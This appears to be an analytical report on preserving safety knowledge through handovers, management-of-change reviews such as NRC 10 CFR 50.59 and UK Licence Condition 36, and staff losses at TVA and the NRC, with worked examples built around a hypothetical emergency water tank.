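In a trial in Argentina, six children's intensive care units switched to I-PASS at different times, in random order. Their handovers improved, but the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 events per 1,000 days in hospital both before and after. The uncertainty range runs from a 26 per cent fall to a 34 per cent rise, so a modest benefit is possible, but one as large as the 30 per cent fall in the 2014 study is unlikely in these units. In a similar trial in eight adult intensive care units, fewer clinicians felt badly prepared by a handover, but patients did not leave intensive care or come off ventilators any sooner.

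Supporters of I-PASS have replied that intensive care units are already careful, and that staff who know about a trial may improve their handovers before the official start. Either could hide a real benefit. They also argue that randomised trials are a poor way to judge complex social changes. This argument is less convincing, because hospitals could use it to dismiss any disappointing trial.

Most other studies have the same weaknesses as the original. *Daily handover in surgery*, a systematic review, found 41 comparative studies published up to April 2023, nearly 93 per cent of which compared results before and after a change. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that after 18 months doctors were still using the format well, but readmissions had not fallen significantly. *Implementation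 of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, an audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital, also found better adherence to each part of the format.

A structured handover with training therefore seems to reliably get people to pass on the items on a list. It probably also reduces harm where handovers were poor to begin with, though how much is uncertain. The Argentine trial gives good reason to doubt the claim in *I-PASS reduces harm and improves communication* that an effective programme reduces harmful errors by 30 to 50 per cent in almost any setting. Christopher Landrigan, who makes that claim, helped to develop I-PASS and has shares in the training company.

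### Handing over a post

Someone leaving a senior post passes on years of decisions, promises and working relationships. The US Navy's rules for replacing a ship's captain are a useful model. The outgoing captain inspects the ship with the successor and, unless circumstances prevent it, has the crew carry out drills while the successor watches. The outgoing captain must also point out the ship's defects and peculiarities and hand over any orders not yet carried out. The successor then takes command in front of the crew, so everyone knows who is in charge.

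A nuclear plant could adapt this for the head of the engineering group responsible for the emergency water tank. The two engineers would need a period of overlap, in which they inspect the equipment together and the successor leads at least one design review while the predecessor watches. A few weeks may be enough for this if the successor already knows the work. Learning the work itself takes much longer, as with the mentoring pairs described earlier. During the overlap, they would cover:

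- Open commitments, including spoken ones. If the predecessor promised an inspector to recheck the whirlpool calculation by June, the successor needs to know the date and what the inspector expects.
- Known weak points, such as a level gauge that drifts in cold weather. These may not appear in any fault report if staff have learned to work around them.
- Disputed decisions, with the arguments on each side and the evidence that would justify reopening them.
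- Introductions to the people the successor will depend on. A telephone number is enough to reach the pump supplier, but a supplier may speak more frankly to someone the predecessor has introduced in person.

Disputed decisions are probably the easiest to leave out of a handover, because the person who won the argument considers it settled. Suppose the predecessor kept a four-metre limit although the maintenance manager wanted three. If she describes only her own reasons, her successor can defend the limit but may not recognise when the manager's objection becomes stronger. The manager could write the opposing case in a few sentences, and the successor could talk to both of them before the predecessor leaves.

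At the end of the handover, both engineers could sign a statement of condition, which describes the state of the equipment, records and unfinished work. The successor should add anything they could not check or do not accept. Signing gives the successor a reason to look closely, since they may later have to answer for a fault they did not list. It also gives the predecessor a reason to make things sound better than they are, particularly if managers treat each weak point as a failing. Managers could reduce this temptation by keeping the statement out of the predecessor's performance review.

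### How far the shift evidence applies

Some good practices for handing over a shift should also work for handing over a post. The successor can check records against equipment, ask questions and repeat the main points back. The predecessor can explain what might go wrong and how to respond, and both can agree on exactly when responsibility passes.

However, shift workers hand over often enough to improve with practice, while someone leaving a senior post may never have done it before. The incoming shift can check much of what they hear against instruments, but a new manager has no such check on why their predecessor made a promise or rejected a design. Mistakes in handing over a post also take longer to appear. A doctor who isn't told about a patient's allergy may find out within hours, whereas a successor who isn't told about an assumption may not need it until the plant replaces its pumps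 eight years later, when the predecessor may be impossible to reach.

Experienced people may also find a fixed format less useful. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* says the benefits for residents are clear, but raises the question of whether more experienced doctors will keep using the tool. A chief engineer's handover varies even more than a senior doctor's, so a list of topics will probably work better than a script.

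A trial like the I-PASS study would be almost impossible for post handovers, because there are too few of them. Suppose 10 per cent of post handovers lead to a serious problem, and a better method would cut this to 7 per cent. Researchers would need about 2,700 handovers, half using each method, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A company that hands over 20 senior posts a year would take 135 years to reach that number. Organisations will have to judge methods for posts by simpler signs, such as how often a successor has to ring the predecessor about something the handover should have covered.

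### When someone leaves without notice

Some people leave without handing over their work, because they fall ill, die, or lose their job and their access to the building on the same day. During the restart at Texas City, a supervisor with experience of the unit left because of a family emergency, and BP did not replace him with someone equally experienced. An organisation cannot predict these departures, but it can keep part of a handover ready.

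Patterson and colleagues describe two people in mission control, each on call for half the day, who had to receive a 15-minute update every day so that they could take over quickly. Most posts change more slowly than a space flight, so a weekly update to a named deputy might be enough. At 15 minutes a week, this would take the post holder and the deputy about 12 hours each a year.

The holder of the post could also keep a short handover file and update it as the work changes, just as DOE advises operators to prepare for handover from the start of their shift. The file would list open commitments, current worries, disputed decisions and useful contacts. It should be in a shared place, because the deputy may not be able to open a file on the absent person's laptop. The deputy also needs the authority to act. If only the post holder can approve a change to the tank level, even a well-informed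 deputy may have to wait while a pump is out of service.

The deputy should use the file whenever the post-holder is on holiday, and note every question they can't answer from it. The post-holder can easily fill these gaps after returning. If the post-holder later leaves for good, the deputy will already have done the job for short periods, though perhaps not its rarest tasks.

After a sudden departure, the deputy and the manager should start with commitments that are due soon and equipment in an unusual state. They can search the person's messages and calendar for promises, as far as the law and company policy allow, and ask the person's regular contacts what they were expecting from them. If the person resigned on good terms, the employer could pay them for occasional calls over the next few months. It should not rely on these calls, because a former employee may join a competitor, lose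 interest or forget.

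## Reviewing changes to rules, posts and teams before they are made

A successor will eventually want to change something, and that is when the reasons behind the old arrangement matter most. Many hazardous industries require a safety review before such a change, a practice known as management of change. US nuclear operators review changes to equipment and procedures this way. British operators must also review changes to the organisation, showing that cutting a post or merging two teams is safe before they do it.

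### The US test for changes to a plant

The NRC could not possibly approve every new valve and revised procedure at every reactor. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the regulation in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, an operator may make a change without asking if the change passes a test. Engineers compare the proposal with the plant's safety analysis report, including any changes since its last update. The test has four steps:

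1. The engineers screen the proposal. They ask whether it affects a design function (a job that the equipment must do), the way staff perform or control that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. If it affects none of these, the test ends here.
2. They check the technical specifications. If the change would alter these, the operator needs a licence amendment from the NRC first.
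3. They evaluate the proposal against eight criteria. If it meets any of them, the operator also needs an amendment.
4. If it meets none, the operator records why and may go ahead.

A proposal meets one or more of the eight criteria if it would:

- cause more than a minimal increase in how often an accident happens, or in how likely important safety equipment is to malfunction (two criteria)
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident or malfunction (two criteria)
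- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result (two criteria)
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel
- depart from a method of calculation that the operator used to establish the design bases or analyse safety.

The regulation does not specify who must sign the evaluation. Operators decide this in their own procedures, typically by having one trained engineer write the evaluation and another check it. At least every 24 months, the operator sends the NRC a summary of each evaluation.

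The operator must keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, but it may discard records of changes to procedures after five years. A procedure can easily stay in force for longer than that, so a successor may find the current version but no record of why it changed.

When an operator needs an amendment, the NRC is guided by the considerations that apply to a new licence, as far as they are relevant, according to eCFR's *Issuance of amendment*. A proposal that fails the 50.59 test may therefore still be safe, but the operator cannot decide that alone.

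### One change that passes and one that fails

Suppose the engineers responsible for the hypothetical water tank want to move the whirlpool calculation from an old mainframe to a workstation. They evaluate the move because the safety analysis report describes the calculation. The move changes nothing in the plant, so it meets none of the first seven criteria.

Under the last criterion, an operator may alter part of a calculation method if the results are "conservative or essentially the same", where conservative means erring on the side of safety. The engineers run several cases on both computers and find that the results never differ by more than 1 per cent. Comments on draft guidance published by the NRC give almost the same example, and count a difference of under 1 per cent as essentially the same because it is smaller than the calculation's margin of error. The change passes, and the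 engineers record the reason.

The plant then proposes to fit larger emergency pumps but keep the minimum level at four metres. The pumps have a design function, so the proposal needs an evaluation. The whirlpool would form in deeper water, so the pumps could draw in air when the tank is at its permitted minimum. That is more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction. Air could also stop both pumps at once, which would be a malfunction with a new result if the safety analysis considered only the loss of one.

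After either finding, the plant must either get an amendment or revise the proposal, for example by also raising the minimum level, and evaluate it again. If the pumps put new loads on the switchboard that supplies safety equipment, the plant could not avoid the test by calling the work maintenance, because the guidance was revised to rule this out.

An engineer who had never heard of the whirlpool could conclude in good faith that the larger pumps met none of the criteria, and the signed evaluation would look as complete as a correct one. The test therefore helps reviewers use recorded reasons but cannot make up for missing ones. For US operating limits, the bases documents make the reasons quicker to find. For other limits, a reviewer could ask where the plant has recorded the reason for each one the change affects, and send the proposal back if nobody knows.

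The test also depends on somebody recognising a change, which is less likely when a practice drifts away from the safety analysis over several years, as refuelling did at Millstone. And because engineers compare each proposal with the current plant, small increases in the likelihood of a malfunction can add up. If ten successive changes each made a malfunction 5 per cent more likely, it would end up 63 per cent more likely, although each increase might have looked minimal.

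### What the NRC proposed in 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to make a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. Most of the relevant changes are in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule unveiled on 1 July 2026 and open for public comment until 31 August. It is just over 550 pages long, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), and would change 50.59 in two ways. The existing criteria still apply until the NRC issues a final rule.

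The NRC would first let operators use risk models to show that an increase in accident frequency or malfunctions is minimal. These models estimate how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor core, and how often that damage would lead to a large early release of radioactive material. Operators would still have to preserve safety margins and backup protection, and the other six criteria would not change. Using a model would be voluntary.

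Calculated figures should make decisions more consistent, since two engineers can easily disagree about what "minimal" means. But a model includes only the failures that the people who built it thought of. If they left out the whirlpool, the model would show no extra risk from the larger pumps. The NRC would require the model to cover the proposed change fully, but an engineer would notice the omission only if they already knew about the whirlpool.

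The other change concerns calculation methods. Currently, an operator needs an amendment to adopt a different method, unless the NRC has already approved it for the same use. Under the proposal, the NRC would approve an operator's programme for checking whether a model is credible, and the operator could then change the methods the programme covers. The NRC argues that the existing requirement can discourage operators from adopting more accurate tools. It expects the change to help new types of reactor in particular, because their designers could improve their methods as they collect operating data.

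A more accurate calculation can also remove a deliberate margin, such as the extra broken rods assumed in the standard analysis of a dropped fuel assembly. When the NRC wrote the present criterion in 1999, it wanted to keep oversight of these margins. The new programmes would focus instead on how operators select and apply methods, so the operators' own staff would have a greater need to know why the margins exist.

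### Treating a reorganisation as a safety change

A plant can become less safe even if its equipment stays the same. Suppose the company merges the tank's engineering group with another, and the one person who used to question pump changes is reassigned. The 50.59 test would probably not apply, because it covers the plant and its procedures. It would apply, however, if a staff cut affected an action that the safety analysis expects operators to take within a certain time.

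Licence Condition 36 of UK nuclear site licences requires operators to have enough money and staff to run the site safely. Operators must also control any change to their structure or resources that may affect safety, grade such changes by their safety significance, and document why each is safe. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can order an operator to halt a reorganisation, and the operator then needs ONR's consent to resume. The condition covers corporate headquarters as well as the site, and ONR expects operators to include changes to the board. The full condition appears in ONR's *LC 36*, a guide for inspectors updated in April 2026.

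The Nuclear Institute's *Organisational Capability Working Group* describes weak organisational capability as a common theme in major accidents, such as Bhopal and Fukushima. These accidents are a reason to take staffing seriously, but both had many other causes, so it is hard to tell from them how much a review of staff changes would have helped.

### The nuclear baseline

An operator can't judge the effect of losing a post unless it knows what the post was for. The nuclear baseline is its record of the posts, staffing levels and competences it needs for safety. *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025), from the regulator ONR, asks operators to include every role that could affect nuclear safety, directly or indirectly, now or later, regardless of seniority. A list that stopped at supervisors would be wrong, because people who maintain safety equipment, write safety cases or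 check other people's work may also belong in it.

The baseline also includes the design authority and the "intelligent customer" staff, who know enough to specify a contractor's work, supervise it and judge the result. For example, an operator that outsources its pump calculations still needs someone who can tell whether they are right.

For each role, the operator explains how many people it needs and why, and compares this with the number it has. It must not assume that the present number is adequate. One person may hold several roles if they have time for all of them and the roles do not conflict. For example, the same person should not run an activity and oversee it.

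Operators must also allow for holidays, training and sickness. Suppose the tank group has 160 hours of safety work a week, and each engineer is available for 80 per cent of a 40-hour week, or 32 hours. The group needs five engineers. If a manager ignored absences and assigned only four, the group would fall 32 hours behind every week. ONR expects a formal assessment of the risk if somebody is away for more than four weeks.

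The baseline resembles the competence matrix from the IAEA's audit method, but an operator has to defend it to a regulator. It can easily look adequate on paper when it is not, because a beginner may hold a filled post. ONR therefore tells inspectors to check that the people in post can realistically do the work.

### Grading a change

The operator then grades each proposed change. The table gives the illustrative categories from ONR's *Organisational change* (2024), which individual operators may vary.

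| Category | Possible loss of safety | Examples | ONR's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major, with possible effects off site | Selling the company; large-scale outsourcing of a safety function | Must agree before the change |
| 2 | Significant, affecting much of the site | New shift patterns; a large cut to a safety team | Gets at least 20 working days' notice and can insist on agreeing first |
| 3 | Minor, affecting one plant or department | A small cut to a team | Can inspect the register of changes and call one in |
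| 4 | Negligible or none | Staff leaving after a project ends | Same as category 3 |

The category depends on what could happen if the operator planned or carried out the change badly. A manager who wants to remove an expert's post cannot claim a lower category by pointing to a plan to train two colleagues, however good it is. This is sensible because the plan may fail, and the review is meant to check it. Someone independent must challenge the choice of category, and borderline cases go into the higher one.

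Managers can still be tempted to split a large change into small ones that each look harmless, which ONR calls "salami slicing". Cutting one person from a team of ten might be a category 3 change, but five such cuts in two years would halve the team. Inspectors therefore check the register for related changes, and operators must review the combined effect of all their changes. If a large reorganisation has to happen in stages, ONR suggests an overarching proposal that covers the risks of the whole reorganisation.

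Replacing one person with another in the same post does not normally count as an organisational change. The operator handles it under a separate condition, which requires staff to be suitably qualified and experienced. Most departures are replacements of this kind, so the review could easily miss the losses a retention programme is meant to prevent. For example, the organisation chart stays the same if the only engineer who understands the whirlpool retires and a qualified newcomer takes over.

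In its 2026 guide, ONR partly addresses this by asking operators to use the review to catch wider safety effects of replacing individuals. An operator could do this more reliably by linking the review to its knowledge audit, so that the departure of anyone with a high position factor triggers an assessment even when a successor is ready.

### The evidence needed before a post goes

Suppose the operator wants to reduce the tank group from five engineers to four. This would probably be category 3. For changes in the top three categories, ONR expects the operator to state the reason and the objective, assess the risks and write a plan for carrying out the change. The higher the category, the more detail it needs. A good case for removing the fifth post would cover:

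- what the engineer does for safety, including informal tasks. ONR advises consulting the staff affected, because they often have unique knowledge of what their work demands.
- where each task will go, and whether the people who receive it have the time and the competence
- the risks during the transition, as well as those afterwards
- the actions to complete before the post goes, such as a retention interview or a period in which a colleague does the work under supervision
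- the signs that would show the change is going wrong, such as more overtime or a growing maintenance backlog
- what the operator will do if those signs appear, and for how long it could still reverse the change.

A suitably qualified person must then confirm that the operator has completed the necessary actions and authorise the change. For the top two categories, this person should fully understand the implications and will probably be a senior manager, and the board or executive team should monitor progress. The operator then reviews the result and updates the baseline.

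Accidents are too rare to show whether one team has become too small, so overtime and backlogs are better warning signs. But overtime and backlogs show only whether a team is overworked, not whether it has lost knowledge. The four remaining engineers might finish everything on time for years while none of them knew why the tank needed four metres of water. To detect that gap, the operator would have to test the engineers, for example by asking them to review a hypothetical change to the pumps.

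### Enforcement in practice

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) makes and maintains the UK's nuclear warheads at Aldermaston and Burghfield. ONR took action against AWE over changes to rules and later over changes to the organisation.

ONR's *Regulator requires improvements at Atomic Weapons Establishment* (2017) announced notices requiring AWE to introduce an adequate process for changing its management-system documents. The chief nuclear inspector said that the failing posed no immediate safety risk, but that he wanted sustained improvement.

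Two years later, ONR published *Regulator requires improvements at AWE* (2019), about organisational change. ONR had already sent an enforcement letter, carried out targeted inspections and given advice, but concluded that AWE had still not dealt with the shortfalls. ONR therefore served two identical improvement notices, one for each site licence, with a deadline of 15 January 2021.

These cases are good evidence that ONR enforces the condition before an accident happens, but they also suggest that enforcement can take a long time. AWE had about 18 months to comply with the 2019 notices, in addition to the time ONR had already spent on letters and advice, and an organisation can lose a lot of people over such a period.

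ONR may also inspect a reorganisation while it is under way. In May 2024 it visited Dounreay, a former research reactor site in Scotland that is being dismantled, shortly after the operator began a programme called "Fit For the Future". According to ONR's *Dounreay* (2024), inspectors wanted to know whether the programme was affecting safety, and also looked at the site's safety culture. Visiting then is more useful than visiting a year later, when the people who could have explained their work may have left.

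### US chemical plants

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal workplace safety regulator, has a management of change rule for chemical plants in its process safety management standard, 29 CFR 1910.119. Before a plant covered by the standard changes its chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities, it must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and who has to authorise it. The plant must also train the affected workers before it starts up with the change. Like-for-like equipment replacements are exempt, and plants do not need OSHA's approval to make changes.

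The list does not include staffing. After the explosion at Texas City, the CSB recommended that OSHA also require a review of organisational changes, including mergers, budget cuts, and cuts in staffing or experience. In a 2009 memorandum to its regional offices, OSHA responded by explaining that a reorganisation or staff cut needs a review if it affects an item already on the list, such as an operating procedure.

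A plant that removed one of two control-room operators would therefore probably need a review, because its procedures would have to change, but a plant that lost its most experienced engineer might not need one. Licence Condition 36 is clearer because it requires the licence holder to consider the organisation itself, even when a staff change doesn't alter a procedure.

### Whether review entrenches old rules

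All of these reviews take time and money, which whoever wants the change must provide, while nobody has to justify leaving an obsolete rule alone. If a better calculation method would save a plant $200,000 but an amendment would cost $300,000 in fees and engineers' time, the plant will probably keep the old method, even if the new one might also have revealed a hazard.

The NRC now makes much the same objection to its own process, saying that operators must seek amendments for tools that "ultimately enhance, rather than degrade, safety analysis quality". This is a serious criticism from the agency that runs the process, although the NRC was also acting on a presidential order to reform its rules. When the NRC announced the proposal, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said it "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The agency estimates net savings of $1.86 billion before discounting,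 but that figure covers the whole package, from siting to licence renewal, so it is a poor guide to what 50.59 costs.

Defenders of review can reply that grading changes spares most minor ones a full review. A British operator's own staff can approve changes in the lower two categories, and ONR expects very few to fall in the top one. US engineers can screen out a trivial proposal in the first step. This largely resolves the complaint about small changes, but not the one about big improvements, which any sensible scheme would still review.

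They can also argue that recorded reasons make obsolete rules easier to retire. Suppose the plant fits a plate over the tank's outlet to prevent a whirlpool. If the record shows that the four-metre limit exists only because of the whirlpool, the engineers can test the plate and ask to lower the limit. Without the record, they would have to rule out every other purpose the limit might serve, and a cautious reviewer would probably keep the limit. This seems right, although better records do not remove the work of the review itself. In the NRC's example of a superior method, an operator could document its reasons perfectly and still need an amendment.

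Expiry dates would require whoever wants to keep a rule to justify it. ANS's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* describes a December 2025 proposal to attach conditional expiry dates to several obsolete regulations, and the NRC lists its "Sunset Rule" as complete in January 2026. This could work well for rules that everyone agrees are useless. It is riskier for a rule whose purpose people have forgotten, because nobody will know to defend it. A plant that set expiry dates for its own limits should at least require a named engineer to find the reason for each limit before it lapses.

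A trial is often a better compromise. ONR wants operators to be able to make temporary changes with a fixed duration, review dates and a plan for ending them, so an operator can try a new arrangement without committing to it. Trials work well for procedures, because staff can go back to the old version the next day, but less well for posts. An operator that restores a post after six months may find that the person who held it now works elsewhere.

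## Checking whether the knowledge has been kept

An operator can audit its posts, interview its experts and review every change, and still not know whether successors understand the rules they have taken over. Operators tend to check whether staff carried out the retention programme, because that is much easier than checking what anyone learned from it.

### What operators count

In the last step of the IAEA's method for individual posts, managers monitor and evaluate the results. The IAEA says in its 2017 report that the method has proved useful at a number of nuclear plants. But the plants' own case studies mostly count work done, such as the training modules Rosatom produced, or people at risk, such as the employees Palo Verde rated as high risk. The table shows how such figures can look good while knowledge is being lost.

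| Measure | What a good figure suggests | How the plant could still lose knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Posts assessed | Managers have thought about who might leave | Nobody acts on the scores |
| Retention plans completed | Staff carried out the listed actions | The plans left out the hardest knowledge |
| Interviews recorded | Experts talked about their work | No successor has used the recordings |
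| Mentoring pairs | Each expert has a successor | The successor watched but never did the work alone |
| Posts filled | Somebody is responsible for each task | The new holder does not know the reasons behind the rules |
| High-risk employees | Fewer people hold unique knowledge | Managers scored leniently, or the experts have already gone |

A drop in the number of high-risk employees can look like progress even when the programme has failed, because an expert who retires without training anyone also comes off the list.

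A completion target has a similar weakness. Suppose a plant has 20 retention plans, each with the same five actions. The first four are to write a guide, collect the drawings, record an interview and send the successor on a course. The fifth is for the successor to do the expert's job under supervision. If the target is to complete 80 per cent of the actions, managers can meet it before any successor has practised the work. They will be tempted to do so, because supervised practice takes the most time and is the hardest to schedule.

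These counts are still worth keeping, because a low figure can show that a plan was never carried out and so cannot have preserved anything. A high figure is much weaker evidence that knowledge was kept. In the Argentine hospital trial of I-PASS, for example, doctors' handovers improved but the rate of preventable harm did not change.

### What inspectors found at the Tennessee Valley Authority

TVA's inspector general, whose office audits the company independently of its managers, has reviewed its preparations for staff departures several times. The findings are therefore a useful check on a programme that other companies have copied.

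By the first review, in 2006, the programme had won a national award and other organisations were asking TVA for advice. For the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Review of TVA's Succession Planning* (2006), inspectors researched best practices, interviewed human resources staff and examined their documents and data. TVA's database contained 41 posts in the top priority band (a total score of 20 or more). Of these, 23 were in the nuclear unit, which had told head office which posts needed retention plans and how far it had got with them. The other 18 were in river operations, fossil-fuel plants and customer service, where managers had sent head office no information about their progress on any of these posts. Some of these managers may have written plans without reporting them, but head office had no way to know.

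The inspectors also checked the leaving dates that the scores depended on. In fiscal year 2005, 64 per cent of retiring employees left earlier than TVA expected. This figure includes both employees who had given a date and those TVA assumed would retire at 56, so it does not show how often employees' own estimates were wrong.

TVA was giving many people too low an attrition factor. An employee with a position factor of 4 who is expected to leave in the fourth year scores 4 × 3 = 12, which calls only for looking ahead. If she leaves this year instead, her score should have been 4 × 5 = 20, and her manager should already have had a plan. TVA had persuaded most of its staff to answer the survey, but many of the dates they gave were wrong. Human resources staff said this was because employees were uneasy about how managers would use the dates and did not understand their retirement benefits well.

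Human resources staff told the inspectors that less knowledge was at risk than TVA had first thought, and that the greatest risk was in specialised technical posts and problem-solving. This is plausible, since so few posts had high scores. But these staff ran the programme themselves, and the inspectors did not test whether any successor could do a departed expert's job.

According to the summary of *TVA's Succession Planning*, a follow-up audit by the TVA Office of the Inspector General (2013-14950), the company had a more accurate model for predicting departures and had introduced metrics for its succession planning. However, managers still did not always act on what they had agreed in talent reviews, where they discussed possible successors, and frequent changes to the process had frustrated them. TVA was still working to put realistic candidates on its succession plans, so even a complete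 list of successors would have been weak evidence that they were ready.

The most recent audit came closest to addressing whether any of this works. It examined a workforce risk that TVA's labour relations unit had identified in 2024, a shortage of routes for recruiting and training workers. The unit estimated the probability at 70 per cent and the financial impact at $300 million. It then completed 11 actions, such as measures to recruit apprentices, and gave the same estimates for both the following year.

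TVA was not measuring the overall effect of its actions, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Risk Mitigation Actions to Support Workforce Readiness and Availability* (2026). Nobody could therefore tell whether the actions had no effect or had helped without anyone recalculating the risk. TVA had completed 13 of its 14 planned actions by the time of the audit, but its system wrongly listed four of the 13 as unfinished. Managers agreed to develop measures of the actions' effect.

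The 2026 audit covered recruiting and training workers, so it does not show whether the programme to retain experts' knowledge works. It does suggest that a company with long experience of workforce planning can complete nearly all its planned actions and still not know whether the risk has fallen. If that is hard to tell for recruitment, where the company can count the people who join, it will be harder to tell whether staff still know the reasons behind a safety limit.

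### The NRC's recent losses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has lost many experienced people in a short time, which should show how much of their knowledge it had kept. It had been growing, from 2,686 staff in January 2022 to 2,885 on 19 January 2025, according to its *August Senate EPW Request*. In December 2024 the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2024) reported that attrition was at or below the federal government's usual 7 to 9 per cent a year.

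Departures then rose sharply. The table gives the NRC's own figures by calendar year.

| Reason for leaving | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 4 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement | 117 | 195 | 144 |
| Resignation | 57 | 160 | 31 |
| Transfer to another agency | 55 | 9 | 2 |
| Other | 20 | 23 | 5 |
| **Total** | **249** | **387** | **182** |

More people retired from the NRC in about three months of 2026 than in all of 2024. Hiring almost stopped as well. In the first half of fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, 289 people left the agency and 17 joined.

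The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on these losses on 28 September 2026. GAO's *Nuclear Power* puts the net loss between July 2024 and June 2026 at about 500 people, most of whom retired voluntarily. That equals about 17 per cent of the NRC's staff in January 2025.

Bradley Crowell, one of the NRC's five commissioners, told a Senate committee in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and added only 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). The NRC's slides show 569 departures in 2025 and early 2026. The two sources would match if Crowell's 510 was the net loss (569 minus 59), but the periods differ slightly.

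The NRC's planned budgets are a poor guide to how many people work there. Its budget request for 2027 includes 2,606 full-time equivalents, according to Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026). The NRC expected to use only about 2,282 in fiscal year 2026, so it could stay well within the proposed budget and still be short of experts.

The retirements were partly foreseeable. An inspector general's report called the NRC "effective at retaining staff" even though a third of its employees were already eligible to retire, twice the government average, as FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* noted. An agency can keep attrition low for years while people who could leave within months hold more and more of its knowledge. An inspector would have learned more about the NRC's risk of losing knowledge by asking which of those people had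 trained a successor than by looking at the attrition rate.

### What the headcounts leave out

Crowell told senators that "the people that we've lost are the very senior, most experienced folks", and that interns and fellows would replace them. He called the situation unsustainable, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Most people GAO interviewed outside the NRC agreed with NRC officials that higher attrition and competition from industry had affected the workforce more in recent years.

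These views are well informed, but they describe who has left. A reviewer who retires after training two colleagues may take little critical knowledge with her, while a less senior specialist may take a great deal. Crowell's warning is a good reason to look for lost knowledge, but it does not measure how much the NRC has lost.

A total of 500 also doesn't show where the losses fell. According to GAO, 409 people left the Department of Energy's nuclear clean-up office in fiscal year 2025, including 180 from occupations the office considered critical to its mission. The office had only 19 nuclear engineers left, with 23 vacancies, and 8 of the 19 would be eligible to retire by 2030. Figures by occupation at least show managers where to look, but managers would still have to find out what the 19 engineers know.

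The NRC is building a planning tool for this kind of analysis. It wants to use the tool to inventory its workforce and project which staff it will need most. After several postponements, it now plans to finish the tool in the last three months of 2026. Because the inventory will begin after 500 people have left, it can list only the skills of those who remain. Managers could partly reconstruct the missing skills by asking current staff which questions they used to take to someone who has left.

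According to an NRC meeting transcript, the agency has also told its commissioners about employee profiles that would record each person's qualifications, expertise and experience. These should help a manager find someone who has worked on a particular reactor design, but they will not show whether that person knows why a predecessor rejected an earlier version of the design.

Congress gave the NRC new powers in 2024 to hire directly, pay more flexibly and award bonuses. By July 2026 the agency had used only the bonuses, paying $335,000 to 18 people for their performance. GAO recommended that the NRC measure whether the powers help it hire and keep staff, and had already made a similar recommendation about the agency's existing recruitment and retention incentives. Such measures would be useful, but they would not show whether the people who left had passed on what they knew.

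### Why faster licensing is weak evidence

The NRC completed much of its licensing work ahead of schedule while it was losing these staff. That could mean it had kept the knowledge it needed, but several other things changed at the same time, and any of them might have made reviews faster.

Crowell explained that applications had been arriving more or less one at a time. He expected more difficulty when the agency had to review several at once for different technologies, and he was also concerned about having the right skills for advanced reactors. Commissioner Douglas Weaver replied that the NRC was not just trying to do the same work faster with fewer people. "We're fundamentally changing the way we do licensing," he said, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*. Both explanations could be true whether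 or not the remaining staff know what their predecessors knew.

The rules are changing too. An opening statement at a Senate Environment and Public Works Committee hearing (2026) describes a reorganisation, a revised inspection programme and a complete review of the regulations, all under way at once. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Departments of Energy and Defense. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency says it will still review each application independently. If it does, reviews may become quicker without becoming less careful.

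Speed is also an ambiguous measure. An experienced reviewer works quickly because she knows which parts of an application usually cause trouble. A reviewer who doesn't know about those problems may be even quicker because he asks fewer questions. Suppose an applicant proposes a tank like the one in the earlier example, with the minimum water level set too low for its pumps. The expert might spend two weeks on the whirlpool calculation and send the application back, while the newcomer might approve it in a day.

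Counting the safety problems that inspectors find has a similar flaw. In March 2026 the NRC was considering a 40 per cent cut in annual inspection hours at existing plants, according to *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026). If findings are roughly proportional to hours, inspectors who now report 100 problems a year would report about 60 with the cut, even if the plants and the inspectors' skill stayed the same. Managers might mistake the fall for an improvement, and critics might wrongly blame it on the loss of experts.

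The NRC could learn more by testing its reviewers directly. It could take old applications in which a senior reviewer caught a serious error, remove the reviewer's comments and give the files to newer staff. For a fair comparison, it would also need to test experienced reviewers who had never seen the files, because the test would include only errors that the original reviewers had caught. If newer staff found 6 of 10 errors, they would be well behind the original reviewers but only slightly behind other experienced reviewers who found 7.

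Ten files would be too few for a firm conclusion. If the experienced group found 9 errors and the newer group found 6, a gap that large would still arise by chance about 30 per cent of the time between equally good groups. With 40 files and the same success rates, the gap would rarely arise by chance.

### Asking successors to explain the rules

An operator can run a similar test on its own staff by asking successors why a rule exists. An examiner first picks some limits at random from those the successor is responsible for, and writes down what a good answer would contain. For the water tank, this might be:

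- what the limit is for (to keep air out of the emergency pumps)
- how the danger arises (a whirlpool forms at the outlet when the water is too shallow)
- what the figure depends on (how fast the pumps draw water)
- what would make it wrong (larger pumps, or a change to the outlet).

The successor then explains the limit without notes, and someone other than the mentor awards a point for each part. The examiner should record wrong answers separately from missing ones. An engineer who scores three because she forgot about the outlet needs a short conversation, but one who confidently says the water keeps the pumps cool has a more serious problem.

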